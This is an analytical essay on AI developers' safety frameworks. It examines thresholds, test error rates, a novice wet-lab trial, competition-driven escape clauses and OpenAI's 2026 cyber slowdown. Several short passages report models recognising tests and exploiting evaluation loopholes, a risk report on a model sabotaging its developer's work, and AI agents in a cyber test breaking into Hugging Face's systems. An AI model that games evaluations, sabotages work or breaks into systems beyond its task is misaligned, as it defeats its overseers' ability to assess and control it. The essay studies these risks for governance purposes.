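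Greater uncertainty therefore leads to later precaution, contrary to the precautionary reply. This is because adopting the policy commits society to its whole cost, whereas waiting another year adds only that year's emissions. Pindyck acknowledged that assuming none of the cost can be recovered may be extreme.

Publishing a dangerous model's weights is the opposite case, because the release is irreversible and waiting another month forgoes only that month's benefits. His reasoning would therefore favour delaying the release. It would also favour delaying a precaution whose cost a company could not recover if the threat proved minor, such as an expensive rebuilding of its data centres. It gives much less reason to delay classifiers, because a developer can switch them off and stop paying most of their cost.

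People don't always know whether they will be able to reverse a policy. Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, found that they should invest less at first if they may be unable to reduce the investment later, and more if they may be unable to increase it. If they may be unable to do either, the best initial investment could be higher or lower. A ban on loosening commitments prevents developers from reducing them later, so it encourages developers to start with weak ones, as Karnofsky said he would have done in 2023. But if developers would struggle to restore a commitment after dropping it, they have a reason to keep it while evidence is still coming in.

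### Which AI decisions are reversible

Most decisions about AI fall somewhere between fully reversible and irreversible. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, suggests judging an action's reversibility by how far its effects would fade on their own and how far people could undo them. It adds that delay also has irreversible effects, since it can gradually reduce an action's benefits or cause people to miss the best time to act.

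Publishing a model's weights is close to irreversible. Even if the developer deletes its own copy, people who downloaded the model can keep running it without the developer's classifiers. If the developer later discovers a danger, it can do little except warn people and help them prepare. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can block a user or withdraw the model. It cannot undo harm already done or take back working instructions for a weapon, and withdrawal becomes harder as more customers build products that depend on the model. Still, the difference in reversibility is large enough to justify a wider safety margin for publishing weights than for offering access to the same model.

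Theft of the weights is as hard to reverse as publication, although it may give fewer people access to the model. Delaying a release does not remove this risk, because a thief can steal the weights of an unreleased model. To avoid the risk, the developer would have to delay training until its security was good enough.

This bears on Anthropic's decision to relax ASL-3 security against insiders, which rested on the view that jailbreaks were a more likely route to biological weapons than theft. A developer can often fix a jailbreak after discovering it but cannot get stolen weights back. If the two were equally likely, preventing theft would deserve more effort. The decision could still have been right if jailbreaks were sufficiently more likely. Anthropic could also restore the stricter standard later, but that would not undo the theft of a dangerous model in the meantime.

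For a company that stops, the most important irreversible loss may be its lead, which Anthropic expected to lose in a long pause. In the two-period example, releasing now is the better choice if the irreversible loss is greater than 8. The actual loss depends on how long the delay lasts and what competitors do during it. Some of it may affect only the company. If customers move to an equally safe competitor, the company loses revenue but the public loses little, so the company's estimate of the loss from a delay may be too high for a decision about public safety.

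A developer can easily restore a dropped commitment on paper, but if Anthropic brought back its promise to stop, regaining people's trust in it would be harder. Mowshowitz's complaint about future cooperation is partly about this. People who made career decisions because of the old promise cannot get those years back, and competitors that weakened their own policies in response to Anthropic dropping it might not strengthen them again. None of Anthropic's four revisions since February 2026 has restored the general promise to stop, though too little time has passed to conclude that Anthropic never will.

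Loosening a commitment can also be slow and damaging. Karnofsky needed a year to get version 3.0 adopted, and the company then faced accusations of bad faith. Viscusi's result therefore applies differently to numerical thresholds and binding promises. A developer can raise or lower a threshold as evidence arrives, so the wording itself gives little reason to favour either direction, provided that nothing irreversible happens while the threshold is too high. A binding promise, however, works only if people believe it. If a developer doubts such a promise and expects useful evidence soon, it could suspend the promise until a fixed date and explain what would bring it back. That might preserve more trust than removing the promise.

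### Whether evidence arrives during a delay

All this assumes that waiting produces information. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) explained in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information about the effects of development would arrive with time whether or not development went ahead. This is only partly true of AI. Researchers can study a model before release, find better ways to draw out its abilities, and test its safeguards. But some of this work is slow, and a delay of a few months may end before a laboratory trial does.

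Other evidence comes mainly from use. The criminal who extorted money from 17 organisations and the Chinese state-sponsored group behind the spying campaign both used AI that was already available. A developer could have imagined such attacks beforehand, but the real attacks showed how much of the work attackers would hand over to the AI. If a developer can learn the truth only through deployment, holding the model is worth nothing in the two-period example, while an irreversible release is worth 30. The best choice is a release that the developer can withdraw, which is worth 53.

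The developer could also start with fewer users. Suppose it gives a tenth of its users access for one period, with a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the harm that would occur before a full withdrawal. If this reveals the truth, the expected value is:

4 − 0.05 × 50 + 38 = 39.5

A smaller release is better than an irreversible release to everyone. At a 5% chance of danger, a full release that the developer can withdraw is better still, but above 8% the smaller release is better. The calculation overstates the value of small releases because it assumes that they reveal as much as large ones, even though a few carefully chosen customers are unlikely to include a determined attacker. Bug bounties can partly make up for this.

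Even wide deployment may reveal little about rare catastrophes. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of causing visible harm in any one period, and a safe model has none. After one period without visible harm, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 5% only to about 4%:

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95) = 0.040

A few months without an attack is therefore weak evidence for loosening commitments, particularly if attackers need a long time to prepare. Clearer evidence might come only from an attack, when it would be too late to prevent the harm.

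Delay can be worthwhile even if the developer learns nothing about the danger, as long as it uses the time to make release safer. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* mentions two possible benefits of waiting: people may make a better-informed decision later, or the action itself may become more beneficial. In the two-period example, if the developer learns nothing, delay is better than releasing at once only if it reduces the potential harm from 1,000 to below 200. If the potential harm were larger, a smaller proportional reduction could be enough. Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model until January depends on the second benefit, because the company wanted time to strengthen security and alignment.

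## Whether more or better tests repair a wrong threshold

Holding a model back to learn more about it makes sense only if tests can supply the information. Supporters of the precautionary reply also rely on tests when a threshold turns out to be in the wrong place or hard to check. They would rather add or improve tests than relax the framework's requirements.

Adding a test changes how many chances a model has to trigger the safeguards, while sharpening a test makes it better at separating dangerous models from safe ones. Only sharpening reliably improves what the developer knows, because the effect of an added test depends on how the developer combines the results.

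### How test results combine

Suppose a test catches 60% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. The developer adds a second test with the same error rates, and the two tests err independently. If either test can trigger the safeguards, a dangerous model escapes only when both miss it, so the pair misses 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of dangerous models and catches 84%. It also wrongly flags 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of safe ones.

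If both tests must trigger, the pair catches only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 0.25% of safe ones. So the developer has loosened its rule even though it now runs more tests.

A developer can end up with this kind of rule by testing in stages. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to start with a simple test, such as a multiple-choice one, and run a more thorough evaluation only if the model did well. This saves effort, but a dangerous model that does badly on the simple test never gets the thorough one. Staged testing is safe only if the simple test misses very few dangerous models.

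Letting any test trigger the safeguards becomes expensive as tests accumulate. With ten independent tests, the developer would catch nearly every dangerous model but wrongly flag 40% of safe ones. It would also act on results that are really reassuring. If just one of the ten triggers, the ratio of the chance of that result from a dangerous model to its chance from a safe one is:

(0.6 × 0.4⁹) / (0.05 × 0.95⁹) ≈ 0.005

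A safe model is thus about 200 times as likely as a dangerous one to trigger exactly one test in ten. A developer that began with a 5% probability of danger should lower it to less than 0.03%, yet its rule would require safeguards. Rules that require a few triggers out of several do much better:

| Rule | Dangerous models caught | Safe models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 60% | 5% |
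| Either of two | 84% | 9.75% |
| Both of two | 36% | 0.25% |
| At least two of five | 91% | 2.3% |
| At least three of ten | 99% | 1.2% |
| Any of ten | 99.99% | 40% |

Requiring two of five tests to trigger catches more dangerous models and flags fewer safe ones than requiring either of two. This supports the critics' case, because enough independent tests could greatly reduce both kinds of error without a change to the threshold.

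Some apparent improvements in testing come from changing the threshold. A developer can catch more dangerous models with a single test by lowering the score at which it flags a model. If the scores of safe and dangerous models follow bell curves with the same spread, lowering the threshold until the test flags 9.75% of safe models would catch about 73% of dangerous ones. Two independent tests catch 84% with the same false alarm rate. Adding the second test therefore gains 24 percentage points, but about 13 of those could have come from lowering the threshold, and only the other 11 depend on new information.

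A more accurate test can also loosen a framework. Suppose a new test still catches 60% of dangerous models but wrongly flags only 1% of safe ones instead of 5%. Four in every hundred safe models would then no longer need safeguards. Someone who rejected all loosening would have to reject this test, even though it misses no more dangerous models than the old one, so a consistent critic has to allow some loosening when it comes from better measurement.

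### Flaws that tests share

Tests of AI models are rarely independent. They often rely on the same elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and extra training that testers use to draw out what a model can do. If the elicitation is weak, a dangerous model may score low on every test.

For example, suppose there is a 20% chance that weak elicitation hides a dangerous ability from all the tests, and that otherwise each test independently catches the model 75% of the time. A single test still catches 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of dangerous models, as before, but further tests add much less.

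| Number of tests, any of which can trigger | Caught if tests are independent | Caught if tests share the flaw | Safe models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 5% |
| 2 | 84% | 75% | 9.75% |
| 5 | 99% | 79.9% | 23% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 80% | 40% |

However many tests the developer adds, it cannot catch more than 80% of dangerous models, while the false alarms keep rising.

The flaw also makes a clean record much less reassuring. If the developer starts with a 5% probability of danger, one clean result lowers it to about 2.2%, and nine more lower it only to 1.7%. A developer that wrongly assumed the tests were independent would put the probability below 0.001% after the same ten results.

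Better elicitation would help more than extra tests. Reducing the chance of a hidden ability from 20% to 5% raises the share of dangerous models that a single test catches from 60% to 71%. Adding a second test instead raises that share to 75% but nearly doubles the false alarms. The comparison assumes that better elicitation does not make safe models look dangerous, which testers would need to check.

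Models may now be creating a flaw that many tests share. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. If a model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test, ten more tests that it recognises will reveal little. A developer would need different evidence, such as an examination of the model's internal workings. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic plans to include such methods in its assessments of models that reach the automated-research threshold, and to check its auditing methods by deliberately trying to defeat them.

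Tests can also share a flaw that makes a model look more dangerous than it is. If every biology test measures written knowledge, a model could pass them all and still give little help to someone working in a laboratory. Ten passes would then be closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

### The buffers in Anthropic's first policy

Version 1.0 of the RSP, which Anthropic replaced in October 2024, tried to allow for imperfect tests by designing them as "warning signs" that would appear slightly before a model reached the level of ability that worried the company. Anthropic was to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during training, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. It aimed for a sixfold buffer between the trigger and that level.

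These numbers are consistent. Suppose the test triggers at an effective compute of 1 and danger begins at 6. A model that narrowly avoids the trigger could reach almost 4 before the next test. It would then trigger that test while still a factor of about 1.5 below the danger level.

That factor was also the only allowance for tests that underestimated the model. If weak elicitation hid an improvement equivalent to doubling effective compute, the test would not trigger until the model reached 2. A model just below that point could reach almost 8 before the next test, well past the dangerous level. Anthropic tried to limit this problem by counting any ability that someone could add for less than 1% of the cost of training the model. With a 50% pass mark on the autonomy tasks, a model could also trigger the safeguards before it could do all the tasks reliably.

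Version 1.0 also covered tests that were wrong in either direction. If a model triggered a test before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to pause training and investigate. If the company confirmed that the buffer was more than sixfold and that the model was not close to dangerous, it could write new tests and amend the policy before resuming training. If a model already in use turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. In *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a discussion on LessWrong, one participant quoted this rule and judged the later approach "slightly worse".

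Even the original if-then structure let Anthropic loosen a test that had triggered too early, but the company had to stop first and show that the particular model was safe. This requirement is close to the higher standard of proof that some critics want, and it avoids keeping a bad test forever.

To make the affirmative case that replaced the buffer in version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company had to identify the most likely and serious ways people could cause harm with the model, and provide strong test evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. It also had to show that testers with the resources of a realistic attacker could not get useful enough results. Finally, it had to forecast informally how much the results would improve with further training and elicitation before the next full round of tests.

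This deals with shared flaws better than the old buffer did in some ways. Testers had to use versions of the model without the safety training that might make it refuse, and to assume an attacker could jailbreak or steal it. Matching a real attacker's effort is also a more relevant standard than spending a fixed 1% of training costs. But the informal forecast is a weaker replacement for the sixfold margin. Anthropic's view was that nobody could yet estimate the right buffer with confidence. That is a good reason to distrust the number six but not to do without a number, because a developer unsure whether it needs a threefold or a tenfold buffer could choose the larger one until it knows more.

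Version 2.0 did add an important protection by requiring Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. In a footnote, Anthropic anticipated "a substantial period" in which it could not rule out the risk even though models were not demonstrably close to the threshold.

### Why Anthropic activated ASL-3

That period came with biological weapons, when Anthropic could not show that the risk was either low or high and activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution. Other developers faced the same difficulty. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

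Anthropic's quick biology tests had lost most of their ability to separate dangerous models from safe ones. Nobody has measured these tests' error rates, but a hypothetical example illustrates the zone of ambiguity. Suppose a test triggers for 98% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones. If the probability of danger was 5% beforehand, a trigger raises it only to 5.4%. More tests of the same knowledge won't help.

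The decision to act in this zone required a rule about which side had to prove its case, not a better test or a lower written threshold. Version 2.0 put the burden of proof on the company, so the threshold in practice was the point at which tests could no longer provide reassurance. That point could be far below the ability described in the policy.

Anthropic also reports that it could implement the ASL-3 precautions alone and without unreasonable disruption to its operations. Treating every inconclusive result as a trigger would be harder to defend if the consequence were a halt.

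### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Anthropic looked for better evidence by supporting what it called an "extensive wet-lab trial", in which people do practical work with biological materials. It described the results as ambiguous but did not name the trial. It was most likely the one reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), published six days before Anthropic announced version 3.0.

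Several details suggest that this is the trial Anthropic means. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body in which Anthropic takes part, helped fund it, and the researchers thank four Anthropic employees for help with the study's design. They call it the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind and describe earlier laboratory studies, including one by Anthropic, as small or short. But they also thank staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, and neither Anthropic nor the researchers confirm the connection.

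Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use it with AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models had no safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks. Together, the tasks resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but they used harmless materials. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

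The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did. The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data were therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

Other measures were more favourable to AI. In the cell culture task, which required participants to keep human cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. This difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, but it was significant among participants who attended nearly all the sessions. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

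To use more of the data, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. This is moderate evidence of a modest benefit, but the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had completed the tasks.

### Why the result supports neither side

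This trial would not justify a developer loosening its biological threshold. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the internet group's success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. That is much lower than the imaginary test's 60% chance of catching a dangerous model.

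Suppose someone began with a 30% probability that AI doubled the odds and otherwise thought it had no effect. If the trial had a 5% chance of wrongly finding a benefit, the lack of a significant result should lower that probability only to about 22%:

(0.3 × 0.64) / (0.3 × 0.64 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 0.22

The trial was better at detecting larger effects, so its result is stronger evidence against a large benefit for novices than against a moderate one. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, so the same result would lower a 30% probability of that effect to about 11%.

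The participants were also poor substitutes for determined attackers. They had four hours of training in using AI, could not work on the tasks outside the sessions, and varied greatly in how much they used the models. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable for estimating either the worst case or the effect of adding specialised tools to a model.

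Citing the trial as proof of high risk would be equally wrong. The main result showed no benefit, and the interval for the pooled estimate is consistent with no effect. The models often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one complete process. These omissions make it hard to infer either a high or a low risk of a real attack, because AI might also help with the missing parts.

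The trial shows that a model can score very well on biology tests without giving beginners large gains. This is evidence against treating a high test score as proof of danger, but it gives much less support to treating a later model as safe.

### Why newer models outrun the evidence

When the trial began on 26 June 2025, participants could use models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. They gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. The paper appeared almost eight months after the trial began. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, which no participant had used.

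Because of this delay, slow trials can support tightening for longer than they can support loosening. If an older model gave novices dangerous help, a more capable model without safeguards probably would too, so the finding remains useful. A finding that the older model gave little help becomes weaker evidence as models improve, even if it was just as reliable when the researchers collected the data.

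Larger trials would make this worse. By a standard approximation, a trial would need about 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as in this one, to detect a doubling of the chance from 6.6% with 90% reliability. A new generation of models could arrive before researchers had recruited them and found enough laboratory space.

Researchers could learn more from smaller groups by measuring partial progress, as Hong and colleagues did. They could also use slow trials to improve quick tests. If several trials showed which test scores went with real success in the laboratory, a developer could run those tests on each new model and better understand the scores. But the relationship might change as models improve or people get better at using them, so the developer would have to keep checking it. One trial, in which participants could switch freely between several models, is not enough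 to establish the relationship.

### When better tests are enough

Better tests can make a new threshold unnecessary when the existing threshold describes the right danger and the tests are at fault. If testers find that they prompted a model badly, they should improve the prompts and test it again. If a test wrongly flags harmless models, they can make it more precise. In both cases the developer needs the improved results before it has to decide what to do with the model.

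No test can correct a threshold set for the wrong ability. If Anthropic was right that its original threshold for autonomous replication was too low, the company would have applied the safeguards too early even with a perfect test of when a model reached that threshold.

Testing also can't clarify a vague threshold. Anthropic's biological threshold concerns models that "significantly help" people who have basic technical training. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much help to a novice is meaningful. Suppose a much larger trial showed that AI multiplied the success rate by exactly 1.4. Developers and critics could accept the figure and still disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold, because that depends on how many people might attempt an attack and how much extra risk is acceptable.

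A developer has to decide in advance what it will do if the tests remain inconclusive. If it requires safeguards until it can show that the risk is low, it has to keep paying for them while its tests are poor, which gives it a reason to improve the tests. If it requires proof of danger before acting, poor tests delay the safeguards, and the developer can save money by leaving the tests poor.

Adding a threshold can sometimes help more than adding a test. For automated AI research, Anthropic suggests it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger less demanding protections. False alarms would then be less burdensome, so the developer could reasonably set these thresholds low.

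## Whether one developer's stricter rule lowers total risk

Better tests and lower thresholds make a developer act sooner on its own models. But the public faces risks from every developer's models, and a rule that makes one company more careful could help less careful ones get ahead. A strict rule could also tempt a company to understate what its models can do. The precautionary reply depends on the assumption that a stricter commitment reduces risk, and either effect could make that false.

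### How a lone pause could add risk

Anthropic attributes its change of policy in version 3.0 to a collective action problem, in which the overall risk depends on several companies and none can control it alone. It argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Duffy and Eadicicco, in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, quote Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down unless regulators step in. Anthropic accepts that the situation it describes has not yet arisen, but thinks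 it likely enough to prepare for.

Suppose a careful developer's models add 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and a careless rival's models add 6. If the careful developer pauses, it removes its 2 points, but some of its customers, investors and staff may move to the rival, which can then go faster. The pause lowers the total risk only if the rival's contribution rises by less than 2 points. If it rises from 6 points to 9, for example, the total rises from 8 to 9.

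A pause therefore backfires most easily when the developer's own models are fairly safe. But a pause is meant for a developer that has a dangerous model and lacks adequate safeguards. If that model alone added 5 points of risk, the rival's contribution would have to rise by more than 5 points before the pause did net harm. So Anthropic's argument counts heavily against a pause triggered too early, but less against one triggered at the right time.

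Whether a stricter rule lowers total risk also depends on the kind of danger it addresses. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can use whichever capable model has the weakest protection, so one company's filters achieve little once a rival offers an equally capable model without any. But if a company might lose control of a model it is training, stopping would remove that company's share of the danger, even if a careless rival carried on.

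### Escape clauses from 2023 to 2026

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the first proposal for these policies, which Karnofsky helped to develop, warned that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones moved ahead as fast as they could. It suggested an escape clause that would let a developer continue past its own limits only if it believed the risks from others' continued development were unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would also have to keep working with governments to restrain every developer, including itself.

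METR added a condition that later clauses dropped. A developer could use the clause to race only if it told its employees, its board and the authorities that it was doing so and that its own work was "no longer safe".

Anthropic's own clause, which lets it lower its safeguards because of a competitor, first appeared in a footnote. Williams and Freund describe how Anthropic later widened the clause beyond extreme emergencies. When it did, it promised to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government if it ever used the clause.

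OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's equivalent of the RSP, has a similar provision. If another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

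METR would have required a developer to admit that it was adding to the danger, whereas OpenAI has to conclude that it is not adding much. OpenAI's condition is stricter on paper, since it rules out any reduction in safeguards that would do serious harm. But it is easier to satisfy if the company counts only the extra risk from its own decision, because several developers could each conclude that they are adding only a little. The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the other developer is also a weak limit if that developer has hardly any.

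Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy reversed the starting point. Williams and Freund explain that the company used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not keep up, whereas it now begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. The policy sets out two situations in which Anthropic must delay:

- **It is well ahead.** Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained before it goes on.
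- **Its competitors are all careful.** There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. Anthropic must then match or exceed their efforts to reduce risk.

If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but it will not necessarily delay anything to do so.

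These commitments do not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic expects. A single careless rival would release Anthropic from its promise to match the others. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it could decide not to.

People still disagree about how much this changed. Williams and Freund note that the old clause made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that the old policy read as unconditional, and that Anthropic could have put the condition in the main text if it had meant it. The commenter has a point about emphasis, because a reader could easily miss a footnote. But the escape clause already existed, so version 3.0 mainly weakened the policy by shifting the burden of proof. Anthropic used to need a reason to relax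 its safeguards, whereas now it doesn't have to strengthen them until there is evidence about its competitors.

### Replies to the competition argument

Every developer can make the competition argument at the same time, as Campos implied in objecting to escape clauses. The argument can be sound for each of them and still lead them all to a result that none would choose. Suppose three companies each add 4 points of risk, and each correctly expects that pausing alone would add 5 points to what the other two contribute. Each has a good reason to continue, because pausing alone would raise the total from 12 points to 13, but the total would be zero if all three stopped.

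This has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back but each gains by going ahead. Karnofsky rejects the comparison. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning". In his view, they would want to race even if everyone else stopped, so a promise among willing companies could not get them to join. He does not name these companies, which makes the claim hard to check.

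If Karnofsky is right, the problem requires a law that binds the unwilling companies. Anthropic agrees that outside bodies should ultimately decide which developers must prove their systems safe and whether their arguments are good enough. METR's clause would have made lobbying for such a law a condition of proceeding. Under Anthropic's current policy, a company that proceeds with a high-risk model only has to describe in a Risk Report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

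Another reply is that a careful developer stops being careful when it races. Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier depends on its being safer than whoever would replace it. In the earlier example, the careful developer added 2 points of risk and its rival added 6. If the careful developer had to cut its protections to keep up and also added 6, the total would be 12, and it could hardly argue that its presence made the race safer. Anthropic's promise to maintain its ASL-3 protections is a partial answer, as is OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the developer it is responding to. But both companies would need stronger protections for more dangerous models, so keeping the old ones would not be enough to stay safer than their rivals.

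Like Williams and Freund, critics also say that a pause can change what others do by serving as a credible warning. Karnofsky, however, expected that in the political climate of early 2026 a lone pause would make Anthropic look deluded and help its competitors raise money and hire staff. He adds that the leader in a race can most credibly propose ending it without a winner, so a company that gives up its lead may also lose influence over the rules.

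The effect of a pause depends largely on the evidence the company can show. A pause over biology tests that nobody can interpret might well look like a false alarm, and a few false alarms would make later warnings less persuasive. A company that could point to an actual accident would have a much stronger case. Karnofsky wants to keep the option of pausing without promising to use it, which would allow a pause in that situation.

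One developer's rules can also influence others even if it doesn't pause development. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which announced the new version of its policy, Anthropic says its first policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones, and that some companies later built biological-weapons classifiers resembling its own. Anthropic is describing its own influence here, and the other companies may have had their own reasons. If Anthropic is right, a stricter rule can reduce risk well beyond the company that adopts it, and a looser rule can spread in the same way.

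### Pressure on the assessment

Karnofsky also objects that the old policy put pressure on the people assessing Anthropic's models, a problem that would arise even for a company without competitors. The pressure came from the two highest thresholds, one for help to state weapons programmes and the other for a dramatic acceleration of AI research. Declaring a model to be over either threshold would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down. The assessors could avoid that by concluding that the model lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards would be strong enough in time.

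Pressure can easily influence judgements of this kind. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a lower threshold for AI research. It admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Because of that doubt, it also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced similar risks, so the company did part of what the threshold required without settling whether the model had crossed it. It could do this because writing a report takes little effort compared with a pause, and a company cannot pause for a year merely as a precaution when a result is unclear.

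A harsh consequence can make a rule less effective. Suppose a dangerous model poses 10 units of risk, and a strict rule removes all of it by requiring a halt. If the company admits to only 40% of the models that cross the threshold, the rule removes 4 units per model on average. A milder rule might require safeguards that remove only 5 units. If the company admits to 90% of the crossings because it has less to lose, the milder rule removes 4.5 units on average, slightly more than the strict one.

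But the company could keep the strict rule and let an independent assessor decide whether a model has crossed the line. If the assessor recognised 80% of the crossings, the strict rule would remove 8 units. The milder rule could remove at most 5, even if the company were completely honest. Karnofsky's account of the pressure is therefore at least as good a reason to change who assesses the models as to weaken the rule.

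Anthropic has partly done this. Its policy now says that outside reviewers of a Risk Report must have no financial interest in the company and should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. Anthropic sends the reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and asks them to respond publicly within 30 days. They can disagree and recommend ways to reduce the risk, but they cannot block a model. The board may finish its own review before theirs appears, though Anthropic hopes to change that order.

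Karnofsky explains why Anthropic did not go further. Many of its employees belong to the same social circles as independent safety researchers and could become major donors to the nonprofits best qualified to review the company. He also doubts that government agencies would want to comment publicly on a particular company. If a reviewer were unreasonable, Anthropic would struggle to respond publicly without revealing confidential details. These difficulties are real, but they are mostly reasons to choose assessors carefully and develop more of them. A company that finds its own judgement under "enormous" pressure has a strong reason to make that effort.

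An independent assessor would not solve the competition problem. If the tests were inconclusive and the developer had to prove its model safe, an honest assessor would have to declare the threshold crossed. The developer would then have to halt on evidence that might not persuade anyone else, which is the outcome Karnofsky most wanted to avoid. Someone who accepts the assessor but rejects the halt has to justify that rejection with the competition argument.

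Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met the automated-research threshold, which fits both accounts of how to get an honest assessment. METR had just found it plausible that the company had met the threshold. It could not force Anthropic to say so, but an outside opinion would have made a denial more awkward. The declaration also triggered no automatic pause, and Karnofsky had predicted that companies would find it easier to be honest when no pause would follow. One case is not enough to separate the two influences.

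### How OpenAI slowed down in 2026

In the same post of February 2026, Karnofsky predicted that no frontier AI company would "actually unilaterally pause or slow AI development (by a significant amount)" because of a policy like the RSP. The best-documented test came from OpenAI that summer. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks in OpenAI's framework if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must then halt further development of the model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

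Two events led OpenAI to act. AI agents taking one of its cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI also announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical threshold. Astra had played no part in the break-in.

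OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026) describe what the company held back. Much of it was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. The table also includes Anthropic's later decision to postpone its next model.

| What the company delayed | Trigger | Length | Did its framework require it? |
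|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Mainly the break-in | Two weeks | Not clearly, since the thresholds concern abilities and not accidents |
| OpenAI: work on Astra that did not meet new security controls | Possible Critical abilities | From 7 August, with much of it still paused on 18 August | Yes, at least in part |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The break-in and the signs of Critical abilities | Until 28 August | Partly, though OpenAI also wanted more evidence that its models would behave as intended |
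| Anthropic: initial training of its next frontier model | A wish to strengthen security and alignment | At least six weeks, to January | No |

The restrictions on Astra are the clearest evidence against Karnofsky's prediction. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards, and that this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its models over cyber risks. The threshold affected OpenAI's decisions even though the company was not yet sure that Astra had reached it.

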